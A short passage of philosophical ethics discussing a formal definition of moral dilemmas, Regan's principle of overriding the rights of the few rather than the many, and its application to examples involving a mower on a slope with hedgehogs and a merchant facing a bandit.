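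Their logic also contains a formula for the dilemma. An agent faces a dilemma between Alice's death and Bob's if each of its actions makes one particular death certain. If it also has a third action that kills one of them at random, one of the two still dies, but by their definition the agent no longer faces the dilemma, because it can avoid choosing the victim. This fits the view that choosing a victim is worse than leaving it to chance.

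Subtracting the minimum reintroduces counting, and some defenders of rights accept this. Regan holds that when an agent cannot avoid overriding the rights of innocent individuals, and each would suffer a comparable harm, it should override the rights of the few instead of the many. He argues, without adding up their welfare, that each individual has an equal right, so sparing the few by harming the many would override more rights than necessary.

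On the slope, this principle seems to favour turning, since the mower will hit hedgehogs on either course and their deaths are comparable harms. It would not permit the merchant to fell a tree to stop a bandit, even if trees had rights, because he can avoid harming any tree himself.
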